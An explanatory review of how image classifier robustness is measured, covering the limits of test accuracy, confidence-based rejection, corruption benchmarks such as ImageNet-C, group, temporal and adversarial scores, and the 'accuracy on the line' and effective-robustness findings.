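# Measuring the robustness of image classifiers: why accuracy alone misleads and what can be measured instead

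## What does test accuracy measure, and what does it assume?

Image classification is the task of assigning an image to one category, or class, from a fixed list. Image classifiers read handwriting, recognise faces and help to diagnose disease. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers that developers fit to examples instead of writing rules by hand. The usual measure of a classifier is its accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly. In *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition*, Zhang, Liu and Suen (2020) reviewed more than 300 works, focusing on what accuracy doesn't measure. They call a system robust if it keeps its performance when the assumptions behind its training no longer hold.

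### From labelled photographs to a score

*A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) illustrates how classifiers go wrong using one with two classes, phones and radios. To build such a classifier, developers collect photographs of phones and radios, label each one, and split them into a larger training set and a smaller test set. For each training photograph, the network computes a score for each class, and a training procedure adjusts the network's numbers so that the right class scores higher. After many passes through the training set, the developers freeze the numbers and run the network on the test set. If it labels 950 of 1,000 test photographs correctly, its accuracy is 95%.

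The split between training and test data matters because a large network can memorise the data it trains on. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks trained on random labels still reached almost zero error on the training set. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) presents the split as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. The split became standard practice after DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, adopted it in the late 1980s. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the agency had spent years funding work on machine vision and translation that came with grand promises, and it needed a way to tell whether anyone was making progress.

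Test accuracy is an estimate of something else. Write f for the classifier and (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the i-th of n test images and its label, and let ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The test yields the empirical error,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

while the quantity of interest is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over an endless supply of further images (X, Y) from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out when R̂ is a sound estimate of R. The test images must have played no part in building the classifier, they must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. With 1,000 photographs and 95% accuracy, chance alone leaves a margin of about 1.4 percentage points either way, so a rival classifier at 96% may be no better.

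Test accuracy describes performance on further images from the same source, but people usually want to conclude more than that. The best-known case is the ImageNet challenge, a contest to sort photographs from the web into 1,000 classes. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and researchers took this as progress on image classification in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that an answer counts as correct if the official label is among the classifier's five guesses. For a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" are therefore correct, while a list of other schnauzers and terriers is wrong. Each image has only one official label, though roughly 20% of the images have several plausible ones, and 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet error rates are not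 error rates for image classification in general, although ImageNet's ranking of models carries over to other collections fairly well.

### Confidence and rejection

Along with its label a network yields a number that users commonly read as confidence. Suppose the network has k classes and gives image x the raw score zᵢ(x) for class i. The softmax function converts the raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

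p(i | x) = exp(zᵢ(x)) / [exp(z₁(x)) + … + exp(zₖ(x))]

The predicted label is the class with the highest softmax probability, and this maximum softmax probability serves as the confidence score. A photograph with raw scores of 2 for phone and 0 for radio is labeled "phone" with 88% confidence. If the gap between the scores widens to 5, the confidence passes 99%. The confidence depends only on this gap, so raw scores of −8 and −10 also give "phone" at 88%, even though such low scores might suggest that the object resembles neither class.

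Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured how misleading a classifier's confidence score can be. They trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then fed it random noise. Its average confidence was 91% on the noise and 86% on the real digits it mislabelled, so the score is not a reliable estimate of the probability that a prediction is right. It is still useful for ranking predictions, because in a random pair of one correctly labelled and one mislabelled digit, the correct one had the higher confidence about 97% of the time.

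Rejection relies on that ordering. The operator picks a threshold, and the system withholds its label whenever the confidence falls below it. Zhang and colleagues trace this rule to Chow, who showed in 1970 that it is optimal for ambiguous images, provided the probabilities are the true ones. That result does not cover unfamiliar images. If a blurred object could be either a phone or a radio, the classifier's confidence will probably be low. But a pocket calculator may be labelled a phone with 99% confidence, because the softmax values must sum to one over phones and radios. The review describes a modification that drops this constraint and scores each class separately with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−zᵢ)), treating the images of all other classes as outliers during training. Raw scores of −8 and −10 then give values below 0.001, so a threshold can reject the image.

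Spratling, following earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, sets the threshold so that 95% of the correctly labelled test images pass. For the phone and radio classifier, the operator would rank the 950 correctly labelled photographs by confidence and place the threshold just above the lowest 48 or so. The system would withhold those correct answers in order to withhold some wrong ones too. A threshold that 99% of the correctly labelled photographs pass would withhold only about ten correct answers but let more mistakes through.

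### The three assumptions

Zhang and colleagues argue that most recognition systems make three assumptions that are reasonable in a laboratory but often false outside it. They write the training set as {xᵢ, yᵢ} and the test set as {x̂ᵢ, ŷᵢ}, where x is an image and y is its label.

Test accuracy assumes **a closed set of classes**. Every training and test label belongs to a fixed list Ω = {1, 2, …, k}, and the classifier divides the whole space of possible images into k regions, including the vast areas where it had no training images. If a customer photographs a calculator, the phone and radio classifier must label it as one or the other. The review gives the example of a perfect digit classifier that is shown a picture of an apple and confidently labels it "6". Developers could add a class for "anything else", but they would have to collect examples for it, and the review doubts that any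 sample could cover everything that class would include.

**Test accuracy assumes that training and test data are drawn alike.** Statisticians call this assumption independent and identically distributed data, or IID. Independence means that the probability of the whole collection is the product of the probabilities of its members, which fails if, say, 50 of the photographs are frames from one video of one phone. Identical distribution means that the training and test data have about the same distribution, p(x, y) ≈ p(x̂, ŷ). It fails when developers train on shop photographs with white backgrounds and users send snapshots from dim kitchens. Even small differences can lower accuracy. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set in 2019, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could, and found that well-known models did about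 11 to 14% worse on the new images. Recht and colleagues attributed the loss to subtle differences in how the two sets of photographs came about. Another suspected cause was that a decade of competition had tuned the models to the old test set, but that would have widened the gap for the more recent and more accurate models, and their gap was narrower.

**Plentiful and clean labels.** This assumption is that the training set is large enough to cover the variety of the classes and that its labels are right. Zhang and colleagues point out that these requirements are hard to meet together, because a small collection is easy to label well but nobody can label a very large one by hand without error. A developer who takes 100,000 photographs from an online marketplace also gets the sellers' mistakes, such as walkie-talkies listed as phones, and may still find only three photographs of a rare valve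 radio. Noisy data can reduce accuracy substantially. In the review's example, a classifier fell from 93% to 72% accuracy when 30% of its training data was noisy.

Ordinary testing tends to miss all three kinds of failure because the test set comes from the same collection as the training set. It contains only phones and radios, photographed against the same white backgrounds. If the labels in both sets came from the sellers, a network that has learned to call walkie-talkies phones is scored as correct when it does so. An accuracy of 95% is then correct for the collection, but it is not evidence of how the network will classify the kitchen snapshots or the calculator.

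### Six kinds of test image

Testers need other images to find out about those. Spratling sorts these images into five kinds. Unaltered photographs that differ from the training data are a useful sixth kind.

| Kind | Where it comes from | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The standard test set | A shop photograph of a phone | "Phone" |
| Corrupted | Clean images plus artificial noise, blur, fog or compression | The same photograph with heavy blur | "Phone" |
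| Naturally shifted | New, unaltered photographs that differ from the training data | A phone with a smashed screen | "Phone" |
| Adversarial | Clean images plus a slight change chosen to flip the label | The same photograph, to the eye unchanged | "Phone" |
| Novel-class | Photographs of classes absent from training | A calculator | Rejection |
| Unrecognisable | Synthetic patterns, or images with their pixels shuffled | Television static | Rejection |

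The entries in the last column depend on what the system is for. Spratling notes that a classifier should still label a smashed phone as a phone, whereas a defect detector should flag it.

Much of the literature instead sorts test images into "in distribution" and "out of distribution", and Spratling gives good reasons for distrusting those terms. Any image outside the training set differs from it somehow, so the boundary is arbitrary. Distance from the training data is also a poor guide to the right response, which depends on what the image shows. Two photographs of the same phone from different sides may have hardly a pixel in common but should get the same label, while a calculator with a black screen may look very much like the phones in the training set but should be rejected.

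The two schemes classify adversarial images differently. Zhang and colleagues discuss them under the closed-world assumption, as cases close to the boundary between classes, where training images are sparse. Spratling groups them with the known classes, since the object is still a phone. Both distinguish adversarial images from "fooling images", which are unrecognisable patterns optimised until a classifier assigns them to a class. The review reproduces such patterns that a network assigned to the digits 0 to 9 with 99.99% confidence. Retraining the network with these patterns as an extra class did not solve the problem, because the experimenters could always generate new ones that fooled it.

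### What accuracy showed in 2020, and what other measures showed

In their review, Zhang and colleagues concluded that recognition was far from solved, although it looked nearly solved when judged by accuracy alone. On MNIST, accuracy above 99% was routine, and later methods reached about 99.87%. On ImageNet, with five guesses allowed, AlexNet scored 84.7% in 2012 and ResNet scored 96.43% a few years later, compared with 94.9% for humans. The review compared these results with the best-known figures for other properties, and three of the comparisons concern the closed-world assumption. All these figures are as of 2020, and the experiments behind them are older.

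For unknown classes, they took a result from Hendrycks and Gimpel, who had tested whether confidence separates MNIST digits from notMNIST, a set of printed characters. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen digit receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen printed character, was 85%, where 50% is chance. The average confidence on the printed characters was 92%. This is weak evidence of the state of the art, because the network had three layers, Hendrycks and Gimpel offered the method as a baseline for others to beat, and 85% was the lowest result in their five separate MNIST comparisons. Handwritten characters from other alphabets gave 96%, and one kind of random noise gave 99%.

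The adversarial comparison rests on Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*. They define the robustness of a classifier f at image x as the size of the smallest change η that alters the label,

Δ(x, f) = min ‖η‖₂ subject to f(x + η) ≠ f(x),

where ‖η‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Dividing by the size of the image itself and averaging over images gives the overall figure, ρ(f) = E[Δ(x, f) / ‖x‖₂]. Their algorithm approximates the boundaries between classes near the image by flat surfaces, moves the image to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. On ImageNet the average change it needed was 0.0027 of the image's size for a network by the name of CaffeNet and 0.0019 for another, GoogLeNet. Two or three parts in a thousand were enough.

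GoogLeNet was more accurate than CaffeNet, with 31.3% error on its first guess against 42.6%, but a smaller change fooled it. This is the kind of divergence the review described, but it does not always occur. Of the two MNIST networks in the same experiments, the more accurate one was also harder to fool. The result also depends on the attack. With the fast gradient sign method, an older and cruder way of finding such changes, GoogLeNet needed a larger change than CaffeNet (0.047 against 0.035). Since no practical attack is certain to find the smallest change, these measurements can overstate a network's robustness.

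Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) observe in *iCaRL* that most recognition systems need all their classes in advance. If developers continue training a network on only new classes, it loses its ability to recognize the old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Their method keeps a limited number of images from earlier classes and mixes them into each new round of training. When they added the ImageNet classes 100 at a time, accuracy with five guesses fell from about 90% at 100 classes to about 45% at 1,000. Some of that fall would have happened without forgetting, since 1,000 classes are harder to tell apart than 100. But ResNet reached 96.43% on the same 1,000 classes when trained on all of them from the start, so the number of classes cannot explain most of the fall.

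These figures support the claim that high accuracy does not guarantee the other properties, but they do not show how close each problem was to being solved. They share no scale, since one is a percentage for which 50% is chance, one is a ratio of sizes, and one is a decline over time. The review also gives a human score for accuracy but not for any of these measures. Zhang and colleagues noted that researchers on each problem were using their own metrics and image collections. They concluded that an important future task was to build a general robustness benchmark that integrates the different metrics, which Spratling, among others, later attempted.

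## How is accuracy on degraded or changed images scored?

To test a classifier on degraded photographs, a tester can collect them or degrade existing ones. Degrading existing ones is easier, and the original labels still apply because a blurred photograph of a phone still shows a phone. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) degraded the ImageNet validation photographs in 75 ways to create ImageNet-C. Later benchmarks still use its metrics.

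### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption. Three add noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four blur the image (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four imitate digital processing (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). A program applies each type at five severities, from barely noticeable to almost unrecognisable, and varies the details where possible, so each photograph gets a different fog pattern, for example. The tester runs a trained classifier on all 75 versions of the images and records how often its top prediction is wrong.

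Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on the 15 test corruptions. In earlier experiments, networks trained on one kind of blur did poorly on other kinds, so a network trained on the test corruptions could score well and still fail on new ones. For tuning, developers can use four other corruptions that come with the benchmark, such as speckle noise and spatter on the lens.

### mCE and relative mCE

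The obvious summary is the average of the 75 error rates, and *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) does report a plain average. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to allow for some corruptions being harder than others. They took AlexNet, the 2012 network, as a reference. It mislabels 56.5% of the images with altered brightness and 92.3% of those with impulse noise. Write E(s, c) for a classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and E_ref(s, c) for AlexNet's. The corruption error is the ratio

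CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_ref(1, c) + … + E_ref(5, c)],

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 ratios. Lower is better, and AlexNet itself scores 100%.

The division changes how much each corruption counts. If a new network cuts its error on the brightness images by one percentage point, its corruption error falls by 1/56.5, or about 1.8 points. The same improvement on impulse noise lowers its corruption error by only about 1.1 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any reference would do, but a different one would weight the corruptions differently and could reverse a close ranking.

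A classifier can get a good mCE simply because it is accurate on everything. The relative mCE therefore measures only the decline. It subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing:

Relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σ [E_ref(s, c) − E_ref(clean)],

where both sums run over the five severities. The relative mCE is again the average over the 15 corruptions.

The two scores can disagree about which classifier is better. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that all corruptions are equally hard:

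| | Clean error | Corrupted error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 44% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Model A | 24% | 60% | 60/80 = 75% | 36/36 = 100% |
| Model B | 30% | 62% | 62/80 = 77.5% | 32/36 = 89% |

Model A has the better mCE because it makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images. Model B has the better relative mCE because corruption adds only 32 points to its error, compared with 36 for A. But A is also more accurate on clean images, so it is the better choice for any mixture of clean and corrupted images. B would be preferable only if the images in use were worse than those in the test and its slower decline continued. Relative mCE is more useful to researchers, who want to know whether a new design resists corruption or is just more accurate overall. It can mislead when used alone. A program that guessed at random among the 1,000 classes would get a perfect relative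 mCE of 0%, because it would be wrong 99.9% of the time on both clean and corrupted images.

The invented figures are close to real ones. AlexNet errs on 43.5% of clean images and, averaged over the 15 corruptions, on 79% of corrupted ones. For ResNet-50 the clean error is 23.9%, and its published scores imply about 61% on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared these and other networks of the time:

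| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by almost a quarter while relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed and that higher accuracy explained most of the gain. A later measure, effective robustness, corrects for accuracy in a similar way, by measuring how far a model exceeds the performance predicted from its standard accuracy. The last three rows don't fit the pattern Hendrycks and Dietterich described. DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but has better scores on both corruption measures, so some designs did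 improve robustness by more than accuracy explains.

Relative mCE also exaggerates differences on corruptions that affect AlexNet less, because it divides by the increase in AlexNet's error. JPEG compression raises that error by only 17 points, compared with 49 for impulse noise. SqueezeNet, a small network, has a relative corruption error of 229% on JPEG images, which raises its relative mCE from about 110% to 118%.

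Testing on many kinds of corruption does guard against remedies that help with only one. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried cleaning images with a denoising program before passing them to ResNet-50, and its mCE rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They thought the program probably helped with noise but blurred fine detail in the other images. On a test with noise alone, the program would probably have looked like an improvement.

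### Groups of images

Averages can also hide failures on part of the test set. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together ten datasets, six of them consisting of photographs, scans or satellite images, with each item labelled by its origin, such as the hospital, camera or region. The scoring depends on the change being tested. If a tumour detector will be used in hospitals that did not supply its training data, *WILDS* tests it on images from a new hospital and reports the average accuracy. If the groups stay the same but their proportions may change, it usually reports the accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy.

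One of the collections consists of satellite images, which are to be classified by land use. A standard classifier was right on 55.3% of the images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, so its worst-region accuracy is 32.8%. On a hypothetical test set with nine American images for every African one, its overall accuracy would be 53%, close to the American figure. If a change to the classifier then raised accuracy by three points in the Americas and lowered it by ten in Africa, overall accuracy would rise by 1.7 points even though worst-region accuracy had fallen by ten.

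The worst group is often small, which makes its score uncertain, and testers can only score groups they have thought to record. Having the right record can matter a lot. For example, doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a drain into the chest, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six networks that had learned from medical images paired with text. They scored each network twice, once on a set in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and once on a set in which none did.

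Because most X-rays show no pneumothorax, a program that always answered "no" would have high accuracy. Sourget and colleagues instead measured how well each network ranks the true cases above the rest, on a scale where chance scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Five of the six networks scored between 0.09 and 0.30 higher when the patients had drains. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had done no better than chance at finding pneumothorax in another collection, so its score had little room to fall when patients had no drains.

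This is good evidence of a shortcut, but not proof, since patients with drains may differ from the others in ways that also show on the X-ray. Also, another network, rather than a person, labelled the drains in the X-rays without pneumothorax. If the shortcut is real, it does the most harm on untreated patients, for whom a classifier would be most useful. An overall score on a hospital's archive would mix treated and untreated patients and could still look good.

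### Years and classes

Photographs also change with time. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) collects five dated datasets, two of them of images. In one, a classifier learns to tell male from female students in American high-school yearbook portraits from 1930 onwards. It trains on portraits from before 1970 and is tested on later ones, with different hairstyles and clothes. The benchmark reports the average accuracy over all the later periods and the lowest accuracy in any one period, the worst-time score. A classifier that scored 90%, 85% and 65% in three successive periods would have an average of 80% and a worst-time score of 65%.

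That fixed split measures how well a classifier performs on later data if nobody updates it. Many developers update their systems, so Yao and colleagues also use a second procedure, in which they train on data up to each date in turn and test only on the next few periods. Under both procedures, performance on later data was 20% lower on average than on data from the training period. None of the 13 training methods they tried closed the gap.

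The 20% figure covers medical records, headlines and paper titles as well as images. It doesn't describe how time affects an average classifier, because Yao and colleagues admitted a dataset only if performance dropped substantially over time. Koh and colleagues had a similar rule, and list several collections they left out because the change didn't appreciably reduce performance, including one of road scenes from different places. These benchmarks are good for comparing remedies, but a developer can't use them to estimate how likely a new region or a new decade is to cause trouble.

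Scoring by class needs no extra records, unlike scoring by region or date, because every test image already has a label. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) broke down the adversarial robustness of 22 networks by class. For each image, they subtract the highest confidence in any wrong class from the confidence in the right class, and set the result to zero if the network's label is wrong. Multiplying this margin by √(π/2) gives a guaranteed minimum size for any change that could alter the label. They average this minimum within each class, rather than over all images as is usual, and report the lowest class average and the range between the highest and lowest.

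Seventeen of the networks classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of them and "dog" in the other four. The networks were trained with many different methods, so the cause is probably that cats and dogs look alike in the images. Two of the five ImageNet networks had respectable average scores but scored zero, to three decimal places, on one class. A score this low means that the network gets nearly every image in the class wrong or is right by a very small margin.

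Shah and colleagues also report that more robust networks treat their classes less equally, but this depends on the measure of inequality. The range grows with the average score. However, they also calculate a Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes and which measures differences relative to the mean, and it tends to fall as the average rises. The five CIFAR-10 networks with the highest average scores have the five lowest Gini coefficients.

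Two networks show why the range can mislead. Shah and colleagues call Wu2020 the fairest of the 17, with a range of 0.11, and Augustin2020 the most unequal, with 0.43. Yet every class scores higher in Augustin2020, where the weakest class scores 0.218, than in Wu2020, where the strongest scores 0.158. These scores need some caution because they depend on how confident a network's outputs are. When RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ran actual attacks on the two networks, it found them nearly level, with Wu2020 slightly ahead.

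### Type and strength of the change

ImageNet-C averages over five severities, so it can't show whether a classifier fails gradually or all at once, and its snow is a simple overlay. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make more realistic changes and control their strength. For each class and each kind of change, they trained a small add-on to the generator's weights. The generator then uses the weights θ + s · θ_add, where θ is the original weights, θ_add is the add-on and s is a scale. Raising s adds a little snow to a dry scene, then enough to cover the object, while the object keeps roughly the same shape and position.

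The benchmark has eight changes of style, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo, and six of weather, each at five severities. It covers 100 ImageNet classes with about 192,000 images. Dünkel and colleagues compared more than 40 classifiers and found that the ranking can change with the kind of shift and its severity. In the cartoon style, the order of the architectures stayed the same at every severity. In the painting style, the ViT network lost the least accuracy of its group at low severity but fell behind at high severity. Averaged over all the changes, ViT came last of five architectures, with a relative corruption error of 93% compared with 57% for the best. That average would mislead a user whose images look like photographs with a slight painting effect.

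A continuous scale also allows scoring by failure point, which Dünkel and colleagues define as the smallest s at which the classifier gets an image wrong. This is similar to the smallest harmful change in *DeepFool*, except that the change here is in a named direction, such as "more snow". With snow, failures accumulate gradually as s rises, whereas with the cartoon style many occur at around s = 1.5. One explanation Dünkel and colleagues offer is that ImageNet has a class called "comic book". A classifier that gives this label to a drawing of a dog is marked wrong, although the label is not clearly unreasonable.

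Generating an image with a strong weather or style change can destroy the object, so the benchmark filters out images that no longer show their class. Human viewers found that about 1% of the remaining images still didn't show their class. Even with no weather or style change, ResNet-50 recognised only 74% of a sample of the generated images. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the generator's training data can make it alter more than the intended feature, so an error in the snow series isn't always due to snow.

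Dünkel and colleagues compared their weather images with real photographs of objects in snow, rain and fog. A classifier trained for those objects did worse on the real photographs, and they suspect that these also differed in sharpness, size and noise. Such differences are a flaw in a controlled experiment, but they are a reason to test on real photographs if the classifier will be used outdoors.

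VizWiz-Classification is a natural test set of this kind. Its photographs come from blind people, who can't check the focus, the lighting or whether the object is in the frame. The images contain these faults in the combinations that occur in real use, so accuracy on them is better evidence for an app for blind users than any ImageNet-C score. However, the tester can't increase the blur while holding everything else fixed to see which fault caused the errors.

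### Average, worst-case and probabilistic robustness

All the scores so far count errors on images that nobody designed to fool the classifier being tested. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe corruption robustness as an average case, meaning the expected accuracy over corruptions roughly as they occur in the world. Adversarial robustness is the worst case, where an image counts as a success only if no change within a small size limit makes the classifier wrong.

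A third approach measures how common the harmful changes are. For an image x with label y, the probabilistic robustness is

PR(x, γ) = the probability that f(x + δ) = y,

where δ is a random change and γ limits how far it may move any pixel, on a scale where 1 is the full range. If one random change in a hundred fools the classifier, PR is 99%, while the worst-case score for the same image is zero. The choice between the two depends on where the changes come from. A camera sensor produces noise at random, but an attacker will look for the one change that works.

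*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods on both scores, using 229 networks trained with 13 methods, ten architectures and seven datasets. To estimate PR, it makes 100 randomly changed copies of each test image and counts how many the network labels correctly. It reports the average over images and the share of images that pass a threshold. At a 99% threshold, for example, the network may mislabel at most one of the 100 copies. With so few copies, the test will usually miss a harmful change that occurs once in 10,000 random changes.

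Four of their results for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 show the main pattern. The attack column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack | PR, γ = 0.03 | PR, γ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |
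| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% |

The standard network withstands nearly 98% of small random changes but none of the attacks, so a network with a good probabilistic robustness (PR) score can still fail against an adversary. Adversarial training searches for a harmful change to each training image and trains the network to label the altered version correctly. It improved the attack score and also raised PR to a higher level than training on random noise did. Zhang, Wang and colleagues say that PR comes "for free" with adversarial training, and they cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve it. They also note drawbacks, including lower clean accuracy and a larger gap between training and test performance. The hybrid method, which adapts adversarial training to reduce the share of harmful changes, loses less clean accuracy but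 took 160 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for PGD and 3 for standard training.

The "for free" claim also depends on which images are scored. The attack score covers every test image, but PR covers only those that the network labels correctly before any change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues defend this by arguing that being "robustly wrong" has no merit, and they quote another paper's view that a mislabelled image should have a robustness of zero. But their method drops these images from the average instead of counting them as zero. Counting them as zero means multiplying PR by clean accuracy. At γ = 0.03 the standard network then scores 92.6% and the noise-trained one 93.3%, ahead of the hybrid at 86.1% and PGD at 83.5%. At γ = 0.12 the hybrid and PGD lead with 82.4% and 79.5%, compared with 66.4% for noise training and 44.6% for standard training.

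On these figures, adversarial training gives fewer correct answers overall for a user who expects only faint random noise, but considerably more when the noise is strong.

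## Does a higher standard accuracy predict better performance after a change?

Evidence from thousands of models shows that, for many changes, the classifier with the highest standard accuracy also performs best after the change. When this is true, developers could skip much of the testing on changed images.

### The case for relying on accuracy

ImageNetV2 is the rebuilt ImageNet test set on which models lost 11 to 14 points. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) describe how they made it. They took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, the site that had supplied the originals, kept to similar upload dates, and gave crowd workers the original labelling instructions. Then they ran models from a decade of research on the new images, and the order hardly changed, as a selection of them shows:

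| Model | Original accuracy | ImageNetV2 accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Even Fisher vectors, a method older than the neural networks in the list, lost about as much as the others. A straight line summarises the results well:

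new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

By this formula, a model at 75% drops to about 63% and a model at 80% to about 69%, so the better model's lead grows from 5 points to about 6. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, which means a one-point lead grows to 1.69 points. The size of the drop was less stable than the models' ranking. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate photographs, the models' accuracies returned almost exactly to their original ImageNet levels.

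Theory does not predict such a regular pattern. The classical result is only that a classifier's accuracies on two sources of images differ by at most the statistical distance between the sources. If that distance is 0.2, a classifier with 90% standard accuracy could score anywhere from 70% to 100% on the new images. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used more than 3,000 models to test how widely the pattern holds. For each pair of test sets, they plotted every model's standard accuracy against its accuracy after the change, fitted a line and calculated R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

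R² was 0.995 or higher on two rebuilt versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. It was 0.990 for artificial fog and 0.984 for satellite images from later years, where the score was accuracy in the worst region. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by looking up similar training images, fell on the same lines as neural networks. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the data changed its accuracy, but the network stayed on the line. If this held for every kind of change, a developer could choose a classifier by its standard accuracy alone.

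### Effective and relative robustness

We can also use the line to tell a robust model from one that is merely accurate. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as noise, blur and adversarial changes. Others used unaltered images, including ImageNetV2, video frames, and ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in varied settings.

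Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% after the change, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The 90% model is still one point ahead after the change, but it has lost 14 points and the 80% model only five, so they want to call the 80% model more robust.

To make this precise, write acc₁(f) for the standard accuracy of a model f and acc₂(f) for its accuracy after the change. Let β(x) be the accuracy after the change that one would expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. Taori and colleagues estimate β from 78 standard models, which had ordinary ImageNet training and no special measures for robustness. They fit

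logit β(x) = w · logit(x) + b, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)),

and w and b are the slope and offset that fit best. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a single point matters more. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors and adds 0.70 to the logit, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. The **effective robustness** of a model is its distance above or below the fitted curve:

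ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

For example, a line through only AlexNet and ResNet-152 in the table above has w = 0.929 and b = −0.484. For PNASNet, whose standard accuracy is 82.9%, the line predicts an ImageNetV2 accuracy of 72.8%. PNASNet's actual accuracy is 72.2%, so its effective robustness on this makeshift baseline is −0.6 points, which is close to what its standard accuracy would lead us to expect.

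A model can raise its effective robustness by getting worse at the standard test, much as a random guesser gets a perfect relative mCE. Taori and colleagues therefore add a measure they call **relative robustness**. If f′ is the model f after some treatment meant to make it robust, then

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

A useful treatment should have positive ρ and positive τ. Adversarial training shows why both are necessary. On one set of videos, Taori and colleagues counted a clip as correct only if the network labelled every neighbouring frame correctly. Adversarially trained networks scored an average of 6.7 points above the curve (positive ρ), but their relative robustness τ averaged −8.5 points. They were steadier from frame to frame than their low standard accuracy predicted, but the untreated networks still got more clips right on average.

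The fit for the standard models was almost perfect on ImageNetV2, with an r² of 1.00 after rounding. It was 0.95 on ObjectNet and on one set of single video frames, and 0.83 on another set of frames whose categories matched ImageNet's less well. The ImageNet-A results did not follow a single line. That dataset contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored near chance. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

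### Few remedies leave the line

Training models to withstand artificial changes to images did little to make them robust to natural ones. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 (1 would be perfect) between non-standard models' robustness to corruptions and their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, was a better predictor than the average across corruptions, but networks trained on those corruptions gained no substantial effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or similar test sets.

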